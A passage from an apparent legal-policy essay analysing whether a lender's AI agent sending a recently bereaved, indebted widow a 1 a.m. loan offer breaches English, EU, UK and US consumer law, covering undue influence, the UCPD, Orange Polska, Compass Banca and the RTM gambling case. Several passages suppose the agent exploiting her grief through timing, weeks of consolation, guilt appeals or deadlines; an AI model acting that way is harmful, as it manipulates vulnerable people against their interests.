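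5. It uses several persuaders against one person.
6. The weaker side has no outside adviser.
7. The stronger side says there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers.

Persuasion may be excessive if "a number of" these signs are present at the same time. The court held only that Odorizzi's claim could go ahead and did not decide whether his account was true.

Two older cases that Fleming discussed are even closer to Maria's. In *Moore v. Moore*, a pregnant woman's husband was shot dead on 30 October and buried on 1 November. A day or two later, four members of his family persuaded her to sign over her whole interest in his estate to his children from an earlier marriage. The court said the transfer could have waited for weeks and expected the family to explain the timing. Since they offered no other explanation, the court inferred that they had chosen the moment because she was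 more likely to agree. Critics of timed outreach draw the same inference about sellers.

In *Fyan v. McNutt* (1934), a property broker and four other people woke a landowner, Mrs McNutt, at 1 a.m. to get her signature on a commission agreement. She asked to wait until the next day, but the broker said the whole sale would fall through unless she signed immediately. The Michigan Supreme Court held the agreement invalid and listed the late hour first among its reasons.

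Maria's lender also chose to message her at 1 a.m., and she had no adviser. But the message didn't insist on an immediate answer, warn her about delay or tell her not to consult anyone. It came from one sender, and her phone is an ordinary place to take out a loan. Only two of the seven signs are present, so excessive pressure is the element most likely to fail. Maria could have ignored the message, unlike Mrs McNutt, who had five people in her house who would not leave until she signed.

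She would still have an argument, because Justice Fleming weighed the two halves of the test against each other. He wrote that ordinary force used on someone with reduced capacity is as unequal a match as extraordinary force used on someone with normal capacity. The more Maria could prove about her exhaustion and grief, the less pressure she would need to show. But he also warned against using undue influence to escape bad bargains. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it on the grounds that the saleswoman used all her charm. The lender would argue that Maria, too, had only changed her mind.

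### The elements of undue influence in EU law

The UCPD treats undue influence as one kind of "aggressive" practice, alongside harassment and coercion. Emiliou (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, quotes the main provisions. (An Advocate General advises the EU's Court of Justice before it rules.) Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if, in its full context:

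- the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence
- this significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to
- as a result, the consumer takes a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to.

Article 2(j) defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". Article 9 lists factors that authorities must take into account, including a practice's timing, location, nature and persistence. Another factor is whether the trader, to influence the decision, knowingly exploits a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

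Taken in order, the elements give Maria a mixed case:

- **Position of power.** She already owes the lender money, and it can see her wages, bills and failed payments. A court could well find a position of power, though the directive doesn't define one.
- **Pressure.** The message contains no threat, deadline or demand. This is the element most likely to fail.
- **A significant limit on informed choice.** She has the true price in front of her. A regulator would need evidence that people who read the offer at 1 a.m. understand it less well than people who read it at noon.
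- **A different decision.** Most of the night-time borrowers in the invented figures would have refused at noon. But 950 people in every thousand refuse the loan at either hour, and the directive asks about the average consumer.
- **Timing.** The hour counts in her favour, and so does the date, three weeks after her husband's death.
- **Misfortune.** A recent bereavement is grave, and the lender's system inferred it before making contact. The lender could dispute its awareness in the variant where nobody knows why the hour works.

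Maria's case fits the list in Article 9 much better than the definition in Article 2(j), but Article 9 is not a separate ban. A seller that exploits a known bereavement breaks Article 8 only if it also uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence requires pressure. However, countries can set stricter rules for loans, because the directive allows this for financial services.

### What Orange Polska requires beyond an awkward setting

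The Court of Justice considered how much pressure amounts to undue influence in *Orange Polska* (C-628/17, June 2019). Customers of the Polish telephone company ordered a contract by phone or online, then had to decide whether to sign it while the courier who brought it waited. Many people would feel awkward reading several pages of terms in that situation.

The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice in contracts* reported that the judges gave great weight to whether customers could read the standard contracts before the visit, for example on the company's website. But according to *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a consumer law blog commentary, the Court added that the practice would not be aggressive merely because customers lacked that opportunity. Undue influence need not be otherwise unlawful, but it must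 involve "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will" through a certain degree of pressure.

So the courier has to do more than wait. As the law firm Vogel & Vogel (2019) summarised the ruling, the extra conduct must make the consumer uncomfortable or confuse their thinking about the decision. The Court's examples include warning that anyone who delays will get worse terms or may have to pay penalties, and telling the customer that a refusal could lead to a bad assessment from the courier's employer. The second example involves no threat, but it makes the customer feel responsible for the courier's job. Guilt can therefore count as pressure, which is relevant to AI agents that respond to hesitation with emotional appeals.

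This makes Maria's case harder, because if a courier standing in the hallway doesn't apply enough pressure, a message on her phone applies even less. Her lawyers could reply that Orange's customers had asked for the contract, while she had not asked for a loan. They could add that Orange had not picked its customers for their misfortunes, so the Court never had to consider how far a trader's knowledge of a bereavement can make up for the gentle wording of its message. The phrase about confused thinking might help her, but it refers to confusion caused by the trader's conduct, and grief had probably confused Maria before the lender wrote to her.

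The commentary criticises the judgment as too restrictive. The Court did not follow its Advocate General, and it gave little guidance on how much pressure a consumer should be able to withstand.

### The Commission's examples of data-driven targeting

In December 2021, the European Commission published guidance on the UCPD that covers personalised selling based on data. In one example, a trader can tell that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life, and uses this to show them emotion-based advertisements at a specific time. This is almost identical to the practice described in the leaked Facebook document. In another example, a company knows that a lender has barred someone who could not pay, and that person then receives credit offers meant to exploit their financial situation. In a third, someone who has bought random prizes in a video game gets advertisements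 for similar products because they are likely to buy again.

The Commission considered that such targeting could amount to undue influence, depending on the circumstances. The three examples matter to Maria because nobody in them threatens, hurries or shames the consumer. The trader knows about a weakness and picks an offer or a moment to match it. On that view, a polite message at 1 a.m. could also be undue influence.

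But the guidance can't settle the question. Luzak points out in *Influencer marketing as a potentially unfair commercial practice* that it is not binding, and a judge who read *Orange Polska* strictly could question whether the Commission's examples involve any pressure. The credit example also involves an aim to exploit the consumer, which a lender that had told its system only to complete more loans would deny having.

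### The British version

Section 228 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has applied since 6 April 2025. Its definition of undue influence is nearly the same as the EU's and requires both a position of power and pressure, but its list of circumstances is different. EU law refers to a grave misfortune that the trader knows about, while the British list includes whether a practice "exploits any vulnerability of a consumer". This item doesn't require the vulnerability to be grave or mention what the trader knew. Elsewhere in the Act, under *Consumer rights and disputes*, a group of people may be vulnerable because of "the circumstances they are in". The list also omits the word "persistence", although repeated messages would presumably still count as part of a practice's nature.

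The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) interprets these rules in its *Unfair commercial practices* guidance (CMA207). According to the guidance, a trader may be in a position of power because the consumer owes it money or "is otherwise in a vulnerable position". Maria fits both descriptions. The version updated in November 2025 gives being in mourning, going through a divorce and losing a job as examples of vulnerable circumstances.

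Pressure can be psychological. In one of the CMA's examples, a funeral director's staff push a bereaved relative towards a more expensive coffin so as not to bring "shame" on the family. In another, a debt collector contacts borrowers late at night, and the hour is part of what makes the contact oppressive. Maria's lender, however, is offering money rather than demanding it. The coffin example also depends on what the staff say, not only on the relative's grief. Pressure therefore remains the weakest element in Maria's case, though the position of power is much easier to show in the UK than in the EU.

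Under the guidance, using undue influence to steer a consumer can also be unlawful even if the consumer would have bought the product anyway, on other terms or from another trader. A lender's agent that pressed Maria to choose its loan over a credit union's cheaper one could not defend itself by arguing that she would have borrowed from someone anyway.

### Unfairness and abusiveness in the United States

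Under American consumer law, a practice can be unfair even if it doesn't involve pressure. The FTC set out its test for unfair practices in a policy statement in 1980, and Congress wrote a version of it into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

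Maria's injury would be the cost of a loan she would not have taken at another time. Even a small loss can count as substantial if enough people suffer it. The lender's best defence is that she could reasonably have avoided the loss, because she saw the price and was free to ignore the offer. In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court explained that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or if they can limit the damage afterwards. The defence would be even stronger if the lender let her cancel the loan for free the next morning.

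Maria could cite the FTC's 1980 statement in reply. The FTC said it would generally leave consumers to make their own choices, but would step in when a seller unreasonably created an obstacle to free decisions or took advantage of one. It named undue influence over highly susceptible buyers as an example. The comparison is imperfect because the FTC's illustration involved fraudulent cures for cancer patients, and Maria's lender told no lies.

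Maria's complaint is about the hour at which the lender made its offer, and the lender could make the same offer at a different hour. The lender would probably also claim that its loans benefit people who need money, but that defends the loan rather than its timing.

In 2010, Congress gave the CFPB power over "abusive" practices as well. Under 12 U.S.C. 5531(d), a financial company acts abusively if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It also does so if it takes "unreasonable advantage" of any of the following:

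- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their interests when choosing or using the product
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

This is the closest of these laws to the philosophical idea of exploitation. Under it, the CFPB doesn't have to prove that the injury was substantial or that Maria could not have avoided it. If she misunderstood what she would repay, and the lender profited from that, she may have a good case. If she understood the terms but was too worn down to weigh them, she would have to rely on her inability to protect her interests. That element is the most likely to fail, because a court might find that someone who can decline an offer can protect herself.

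In April 2023, the CFPB issued a policy statement that would have helped her. It interpreted the law broadly, so that a company could be liable for taking unreasonable advantage of a misunderstanding it had not caused. The agency withdrew the statement in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The statute did not change, and state attorneys general can also enforce it against many companies, but they and the courts now have to interpret "unreasonable advantage" without the CFPB's guidance.

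### What would strengthen Maria's case

Each test has a gap that the original message leaves open and that further evidence or a few more messages could fill.

| Test | Element most likely to fail | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| English presumed undue influence | A relationship of trust | Weeks of financial advice from the agent that Maria came to depend on |
| Undue influence in *Odorizzi* | Excessive pressure | A deadline, repeated messages, or advice not to wait and ask her family |
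| UCPD, Articles 2(j), 8 and 9 | Pressure | Warnings about delay, or appeals to guilt when she hesitates |
| UK Act, section 228 | Pressure | The same, with less doubt about the lender's position of power |
| FTC unfairness | Harm she could not reasonably avoid | Proof that night-time borrowers misjudge the cost and can't cancel |
| CFPB abusiveness | Inability to protect her interests | Proof that she misunderstood the cost, or that she reasonably relied on the agent to act for her |

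The noon mailing would probably pass all six tests unless its terms or wording were objectionable, and so would the pension message.

### Whether data is power and a friendly message is pressure

The main dispute in Europe is how broadly to interpret "position of power" and "pressure". Drafters wrote these terms with salesmen and debt collectors in mind, but a seller that knows about someone's bereavement may be able to influence that person without behaving like either.

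Power is the easier element to establish. BEUC's *EU consumer protection* (2021), a study of how well the UCPD addresses data mining and nudging, treats the relationship between sellers and consumers online as structurally unequal. On that view, what a company knows about its customers is part of its power over them. In an article that year, Brent Mittelstadt, Johann Laux and Sandra Wachter argued that regulators should also consider market power, because a few large companies control most targeted advertising.

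The objection to treating customer data as a source of power is that almost every business now holds such data. Even a bookshop with a loyalty card would have a position of power over its customers, so requiring such a position would exclude hardly any businesses.

This objection is weaker than it looks because the definition requires the trader to *exploit* its power to apply pressure. Even if a court found that the bookshop had power over its customers, that alone would not be undue influence. Courts could sensibly judge a seller's power by what it can do with its data. By choosing the hour at which it contacts people, Maria's lender can more than double the share who borrow, so it would struggle to argue that it has no power over them.

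Maria's lender would probably be in a position of power even without the data, because she owes it money. The harder case is a company she has never dealt with that buys a list of recently bereaved people. It can't call in a debt or close her account, so its power would have to come from the data alone. The British guidance seems to cover this company because Maria is in a vulnerable position, but it is unclear from the text of the UCPD whether power of this kind is enough.

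"Pressure" is harder to interpret broadly. In ordinary speech, someone who sends a friendly message and accepts silence as an answer hasn't put anyone under pressure. The word is also part of the definition of undue influence, which is listed alongside harassment and coercion, and *Orange Polska* requires some forcing of the consumer's will. Aggressive practices can be a crime in Britain, which gives judges another reason not to read the word too loosely.

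Supporters of a broader reading can point to the rule on misfortune, which makes more sense if the misfortune can supply some of the pressure. The rule would add little if it applied only to traders that, for example, shout at a widow, because shouting at her is already aggressive whether or not the trader knows about her loss. Maria's unpaid bills were already putting pressure on her, and the lender took advantage of that at the hour when she was least able to resist. In a dispute over insurance sold alongside loans, Emiliou accepted that a borrower's need for money, complicated contracts and a short time to decide were all relevant to undue influence. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that an app's design can be undue influence if it uses data and behavioural weaknesses to keep people online for longer, and such an app doesn't threaten its users either.

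The broader reading is plausible, but it would require a court to find pressure in Maria's circumstances, while the definition refers to pressure that the trader applies. Under current law, the first message alone is probably not undue influence. A regulator would have a much better case if the agent wrote every night, or if it responded to her hesitation with a deadline or an appeal to her duty to her family.

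A friendly tone would not protect the lender in that case. Odorizzi's visitors also told him they were trying to help, and they got his signature partly because he trusted them. An agent that consoles Maria for several weeks and then recommends a loan could create the trust that English courts look for in contract cases. In the United States, it could encourage her to rely on the lender to act in her interests. Both the trust and the encouragement may be easier to prove if the agent seems kinder.

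A regulator that can't prove pressure can instead rely on Article 5 of the UCPD, which bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' decisions. British law has a similar rule. Professional diligence means the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a trader acting honestly and in good faith. The regulator would still have to show that the timing was likely to change people's decisions, but not that the lender had power over them or put them under pressure. The lender couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors also write to the bereaved at 1 a.m., since the CMA warns that a dishonest practice can breach this standard even if it is common in the trade.

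## The average consumer, the vulnerable consumer and the person targeted alone

Under any part of the UCPD, a regulator acting against Maria's lender has to show that the timing was likely to change a consumer's decision. Whether it can depends largely on which consumer the court imagines. Someone calmly comparing loans in the afternoon would probably ignore a costly offer that a new widow with unpaid bills might accept at 1 a.m. EU judges normally start with a consumer much closer to the first.

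### The egg case and what the test asks

The average-consumer standard comes from a dispute over eggs sold by a German company, Gut Springenheide. The packs were marked "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" and contained a slip of paper praising the effect of the feed on the eggs' quality, but the six cereals made up only 60% of what the hens ate. The local food office told the company to remove the description and the slip, and an appeal court agreed that they were likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked whether judges should find out what real shoppers expected or work from an idealised buyer.

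In *Gut Springenheide GmbH, Rudolf Tusky and Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice adopted an idealised buyer as its standard. National judges must consider what an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", would presumably expect. They can usually work this out themselves. If they find it particularly difficult, they may order a survey, and national law then determines what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban.

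The average-consumer standard grew out of cases in which the Court weighed the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods, as Emiliou explains. A country that protected its most gullible shoppers could have kept out almost any import with an unfamiliar label. The UCPD adopted the standard in 2005. Under its preamble, judges should take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account, and the test is not statistical.

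Under the general ban in Article 5, a regulator has to show that a practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour or is likely to. This means that the practice appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The lender's invented figures are evidence that consumers decided differently, but not that their judgement was impaired.

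The lender would also argue that the average consumer would refuse the loan, since nearly everyone does, even at 1 a.m. But the average consumer test isn't statistical, and the egg judgment allowed for bans on descriptions that mislead only some buyers. The Court also held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that a decision to enter a shop can be a "transactional decision", so a decision to open the loan application might be one too. Many more people probably open the application than take the loan.

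### Targeted groups and vulnerable groups

Article 5 departs from the general standard in two situations, and in both the court considers the average member of a group.

| | Targeted groups, Article 5(2) | Vulnerable groups, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | The seller directs the practice at a particular group | The practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group |
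| Why the group is vulnerable | No vulnerability needed | Mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity |
| What the seller could foresee | Irrelevant | The seller could reasonably be expected to foresee the group's vulnerability |

Under the rule for targeted groups, a court would judge a toy advertisement aimed at children by its effect on an average child. The rule for vulnerable groups also covers sellers who target no particular group. If a company advertises a miracle cure to the whole country and only seriously ill people believe it, the court can judge the advertisement from their perspective.

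Article 5(3) does not list bereavement or debt as causes of vulnerability. The directive's preamble introduces similar characteristics with the words "such as", and the Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as open and includes vulnerability that depends on context. A strict judge could still limit the article to the three causes it lists. Another obstacle is that the article covers practices likely to distort the behaviour "only" of a vulnerable group, and a loan offer at 1 a.m. might also sway people who are merely tired.

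Article 8, on aggressive practices, mentions only the average consumer. The group rules probably apply there too, because the Court of Justice has said that Articles 6 to 8 spell out how the criteria in Article 5(2) apply to particular kinds of practice.

### Compass Banca

According to Hinrichs and De Hert's *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025), the case was the first in which a national court asked whether the concept of the average consumer needed updating. From January 2015 to July 2018, the Italian lender Compass Banca offered borrowers insurance together with personal loans. The policies covered risks with no necessary link to the loan, and customers could borrow without buying one. But those who bought a policy signed both contracts at the same time, and Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, thought that many saw the loan and insurance as a single offer.

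During the investigation, Compass offered to make it clearer that the insurance was optional and to let every customer cancel it without affecting the loan. The authority also wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. Compass refused, arguing that this was disproportionate and that its competitors faced no such requirement. It proposed instead to contact customers seven days after they signed, ask whether they wanted to keep the insurance, and pay the premium for that week. Customers would then have been reconsidering insurance they already had, whereas the authority's plan would have had them decide before signing anything for it.

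The authority rejected the proposal. In November 2019 it found the practice aggressive, banned it and fined Compass 4.7 million euros. Compass lost in a regional court and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The first was whether the average consumer is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory, or a person with "bounded rationality", who acts on incomplete information and reacts to how a seller presents an offer.

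The Court of Justice kept the old definition of the average consumer in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024) but ruled that it leaves room for "constraints, such as cognitive biases". A well-informed consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, which doesn't include the details of the particular deal. A reasonably observant consumer can still make mistakes. The judges noted that they had already accepted that attention varies with the type of product and that ordinary people can't follow the technical details of some offers.

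Under the ruling, an authority must prove that, in the circumstances of the case, the practice affects a reasonably observant person so strongly that it materially distorts their behaviour. Showing only that the practice might trigger a bias is not enough.

The Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always unfair. Having customers sign both contracts without a gap in between doesn't amount to pressure, even if they get the impression that the insurance is compulsory. That impression could, however, make the practice misleading. An authority can't require a gap as a general precaution unless national law provides for it. It can order a particular seller to introduce one after finding that the seller acted unfairly, but only if no equally effective measure would restrict the business less.

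The Council of State, which had raised the question of bounded rationality, closed the case in July 2025. It still required proof of undue influence or of a capacity to limit the customer's choice considerably, and without that proof the bank's joint offer was not in itself aggressive, according to the summary in Giustizia amministrativa (2025), the newsletter of Italy's administrative courts.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, thinks it lowered the standard of diligence that consumers have to meet. Bartolini (2025), in *Il “consumatore medio” in crisi di identità*, calls the court's answer commendably lukewarm. Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold of proof, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. The requirement of proof "in the particular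 circumstances" supports their reading, because each authority will have to collect its own evidence for each practice.

The Commission funded an experiment on dark patterns that counted how often careful participants chose against their own preferences. A regulator could gather such evidence in a similar way by testing the lender's message at night and at noon.

Grief and exhaustion are less certain to count as "constraints", a word the Court didn't define. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, reads the judgment as allowing courts to consider limitations including cognitive biases, which suggests that other kinds could qualify. Emiliou had suggested that the average consumer might be unable to act rationally when buying something people tend to buy "under emotional stress", and also mentioned economic pressure. When the judges called for realism, they cited the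 paragraph on emotional stress but didn't repeat the example. Emotional stress describes buying a funeral better than taking out a loan, though people often take out loans under economic pressure.

*Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on a consumer law blog, argues that better psychology alone can't settle who the average consumer is. On this view, a judge who decides how observant people ought to be is also deciding how much protection they deserve. That seems right, because an experiment could show that one widow in twenty misjudges a loan at night, but it couldn't show whether that is too many.

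### The American and British standards

The FTC uses a similar figure, the consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC judges a claim directed mainly at one group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Terminally ill people, for example, may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, while doctors can read a drug advertisement with more knowledge than the public. A practice can count as deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

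This targeted-audience rule has no list of infirmities, so the newly bereaved could easily be the relevant group. But the rule covers only deception, and every statement in the message Maria received is true. The FTC would have to show that the message as a whole gave a false impression, such as that she had to borrow to settle her late husband's debts. Otherwise, the FTC would have to rely on the test for unfair practices, where her grief is relevant to whether she could reasonably have avoided the harm.

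British law covers people in Maria's position more directly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has rules for targeted and vulnerable groups much like those in the UCPD, but it recognises that circumstances can make a group vulnerable. The CMA's guidance gives mourning as an example, so nobody has to argue about whether grief is an infirmity. A regulator relying on the vulnerable-group rule would still have to show that the lender could reasonably have been expected to foresee the vulnerability.

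The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British lenders, goes further in its guidance and treats life events as one of four drivers of vulnerability, alongside poor health, low financial resilience and low capability. By this measure, about half of British adults had some characteristic of vulnerability in 2020. The definition makes sense for a regulator that wants banks to train their staff, but a legal category that covers half the population doesn't help a court much in deciding who needs special protection.

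### Where vulnerability comes from

In their 2014 book *Vulnerability*, the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds offered a broader scheme than lists of infirmities, which treat vulnerability as a trait of certain people. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human, since everyone needs sleep and depends on others. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances and may pass in days or last for years. Some situational vulnerability is "pathogenic", meaning it comes from abusive or unjust relationships, or from attempts to help that make matters worse.

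Maria gets tired and grieves as anyone would, and she has just lost her husband and his wages. Her vulnerability would become pathogenic if the bank invited her to register the death so that it could support her, then used the registration to sell her a loan. A badly designed legal protection could have the same result. If it stopped lenders from contacting bereaved customers at all, some customers would miss the message about a survivor's pension.

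The scheme is useful because it shows who could reduce each source of vulnerability. Nobody can prevent grief, but a pension office can pay survivors sooner and a lender can send its offers at another time. The scheme is less useful for deciding when a seller has broken the law, since all three kinds of vulnerability can exist without anyone exploiting them.

Natali Helberger and colleagues argued in 2022 that everyone is vulnerable online. Sellers design the places where people shop, observe what they do there and can keep adjusting the design until something works. A customer who resists an offer today may have a bad week next month, and the seller can detect that and try again. On this account, a law that treats the vulnerable consumer as an exception is mistaken. Hinrichs and De Hert note that the Court of Justice did not take up the idea of universal vulnerability in *Compass Banca*.

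The evidence supports part of this account. The dark patterns in the Commission's experiment worked on careful participants as well as hurried ones, so ordinary attentiveness offers little defence against manipulative design. But the experiments on personal data mostly found small or uncertain effects, so it is doubtful that sellers can already find everyone's weak moment. And if everyone is vulnerable, vulnerability no longer explains why writing to Maria three weeks after a funeral seems worse than writing to her a year later.

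### Whether a trigger defines a group

The rule for targeted groups offers a way to take Maria's situation into account without declaring everyone vulnerable:

1. Courts judge a practice aimed at a group by its effect on that group's average member.
2. The trigger for a message defines the group at which the seller aims it.
3. So courts should judge outreach to newly bereaved and indebted people by how such people decide.

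A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a share *s* of the lender's customers resembles Maria. Then the average effect of moving a message from noon to 1 a.m. is

average effect = s × (effect on people like Maria) + (1 − s) × (effect on everyone else)

If one customer in a hundred resembles Maria, and the later hour raises the borrowing rate by 3 percentage points in her group and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect across all customers is 0.03 percentage points. A regulator has to decide whose behaviour to measure, even though the legal test isn't statistical, and an effect that is clear among people like Maria almost disappears in the average for all customers.

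Premise 1 comes directly from Article 5(2). The agent applies the same rule to every customer and sends the offer to all who meet its conditions, so the recipients form a group, even though the lender might argue that its agent writes to individuals. The article's wording also supports this reading, because even the general standard refers to the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed", and the night-time offer reaches only the selected group.

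The Commission's 2021 guidance suggests that for highly personalised practices, a court could take the perspective of the single person targeted. This would help Maria, but it fits badly with *Compass Banca*, where the Court of Justice described the average consumer as an objective standard that doesn't depend on what the person concerned actually knows. If the court instead considers everyone who would have set off the same trigger, it can take account of grief and debt without reconstructing Maria's state of mind.

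Premise 2 raises the question of how narrowly to define the group. Maria belongs to the lender's borrowers, to those with failed payments, and to the recently bereaved among them. The lender would prefer the widest of these groups, and her lawyers would prefer the narrowest. The best definition is probably the one the lender's own system used. If the system required both a death and a shortage of money, those conditions define the group, and the lender has little basis for objecting to them because it chose them.

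This argument becomes circular if a system selects people by uplift alone, since the group then consists of customers predicted to buy because of the message. Some will predictably make a decision they would not otherwise have made, but so will some people who see a shop's umbrella advertisement when it rains. If that were enough, every advertisement that reached the right audience would count as material distortion. The regulator must therefore prove the other part of the test, that the message appreciably impaired these customers' ability to make an informed choice.

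Someone relying on the rule for vulnerable groups would also have to show that the group was clearly identifiable and that its weakness was foreseeable. The group is easier to identify here than in the mass advertising the drafters had in mind, because the lender has a list of everyone its agent contacted. Foreseeability is easy to show where the system inferred a death, since any lender could reasonably be expected to know that grief can cloud judgement.

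The variant in which nobody knows why 1 a.m. works is harder. The list of recipients still identifies the group, but the lender would say that it couldn't foresee a weakness it had never heard of. That excuse is weaker after repeated campaigns, because the test is what a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee, and a lender that sees borrowing more than double at an odd hour has a good reason to find out who is borrowing. The rule for targeted groups doesn't require foresight, though the lender could still dispute that it had "directed" anything at bereaved people.

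The conclusion therefore holds, at least where the system uses the life event to choose its audience. But it establishes only whose decisions the court should consider. The regulator must still prove that the timing distorted those decisions, and there is very little research on how recently bereaved people respond to offers.

The argument also gives sensible results in the other variants. The noon mailing goes to every customer, so a court would apply the ordinary average-consumer test unless the rule for vulnerable groups applied. The pension message is aimed at the bereaved, so a court would judge it by its effect on them. But telling them about a right they have improves their ability to decide.

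### Certainty, accuracy and the most vulnerable

Goanta objects to the broader effort to define vulnerability for each individual, and several of these objections also apply to groups defined by a trigger.

One objection concerns legal certainty. Businesses can't know what to do if their duties change from person to person according to opaque assessments, and lower courts in different countries will draw the lines differently. The objection is weaker when a trigger defines the group, because the seller chose the conditions and can read them before sending anything. But if a model selected the audience using thousands of variables, the seller may be unable to describe that audience in words. This would be especially hard for small businesses that rent such a model from a software company.

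Goanta also argues that profiling people is too unreliable to justify legal consequences for individuals. A payment to a funeral director might be for a neighbour's funeral or the customer's own funeral plan. But a lender that uses such inferences to sell loans can't easily claim they are too unreliable to count against it. Errors still matter, because if only 60 of 100 selected customers are bereaved, a study of all 100 will understate the message's effect on the bereaved. And a widow whose loss doesn't show up in her payments may not benefit from the rule.

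The most serious objection is that a focus on individuals could crowd out protection for children, people with addictions and people who struggle with technology, who need safeguards whether or not a seller has targeted them. As Goanta writes, "If anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable." This is a strong argument against replacing the existing categories with personal ones, but it is weaker against the argument from triggers, which leaves the rule for vulnerable groups as it is. Still, regulators have limited staff, and every case about a lender's timing takes people away from other work.

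Finally, Goanta worries that lawyers have become preoccupied with platforms and interfaces, while people still lie to consumers and play on their emotions. The argument from triggers also applies when no software is involved. A salesman who reads the death notices and phones the widows has chosen his audience by a life event.

### Changing the benchmark or clarifying it

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants lawmakers to change the benchmark. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels research centre whose members include technology companies and regulators, would rather they clarify it.

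The case for change is that clarification has been slow and has little force. The Commission's guidance on personalised selling doesn't bind courts, and almost seven years passed between the opening of the Compass investigation and the Council of State's decision. After that decision, the authority still needed to prove distortion in each case. It also seems odd to start by assuming a confident, attentive buyer and make consumers argue for exceptions if online sellers have a structural advantage over everyone.

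Those who favour clarification can reply that the Court has already said the average consumer is fallible. Businesses and judges have more than 25 years of case law on the average consumer, and a new concept would start the disputes again. A benchmark that assumed everyone was easily misled might also stop harmless advertising, or lead courts to treat capable adults as unable to manage their own affairs.

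For cases like Maria's, it would probably be enough for lawmakers to clarify that the conditions a seller uses to select people define a group, and that temporary states such as grief can impair an average member's judgement. BEUC's case for a new benchmark is stronger for manipulative websites that treat all visitors alike, because this clarification would not help there.

Either reform would leave regulators short of evidence, because the lender holds the records of whom it contacted, when, and what they did next. BEUC has also called for traders to carry more of the burden of proof. Under the UCPD, who carries it depends on national law, and one of Compass's main complaints was that the Italian authority had unfairly shifted it to the bank. Requiring Maria's lender to show that its night-time customers understood what they were signing might help her more than any new description of the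 average consumer.

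## What the seller knew and what the customer agreed to

Even if a regulator proves that the 1 a.m. offer distorts the decisions of recently bereaved borrowers, the lender could reply that Maria agreed to marketing when she opened her account, and that no employee knew her husband had died. English judges have considered both kinds of reply since 2025, in lawsuits that gamblers and their families brought against betting companies.

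### The Sky Betting case

A man the courts call RTM opened an account with Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017. He described himself as a "recovering online gambling addict", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). For about two years the company profiled him, mainly from his transactions, and sent him personalised offers. He later sued, arguing that the offers had fed his compulsion and that he had never validly agreed to them.

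The Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) describes how RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. He received no marketing at first, but the company's records showed that he turned it on in July 2017, and offers began two days later. In March 2018 the company asked its customers to consent again. Its records showed that on 6 April RTM scrolled through the new terms and ticked boxes to confirm he had read and accepted them. He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the text go away.

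Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the company has to prove it. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM's consent fell short. She looked for real understanding and agreement or, failing that, a free decision not to bother with the details. She accepted that RTM had the legal capacity to consent and that he "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it", but his clicks came from the same craving that the marketing served. She recognised that even the best consent form could not rule out such cases, and held that the company bore that risk.

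The Court of Appeal reversed her decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held, and the other two judges agreed, that consent is something a person does, not a state of mind. The company must show that the customer signalled agreement and that the signal met all four criteria. A court judges this from what the two sides communicated and from the general relationship between the company and its customers. Whether this particular customer was vulnerable is irrelevant. Companies still can't rely on pre-ticked boxes.

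Warby's main reason was that no company could be sure of complying with the High Court's test, because any customer who ticks a box might have a hidden addiction or, in an example from the hearing, be acting under blackmail. He added that the law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their unwise and even irrational decisions. The company had also had no fair chance to respond, because RTM had argued that he never agreed, not that his addiction made his agreement invalid.

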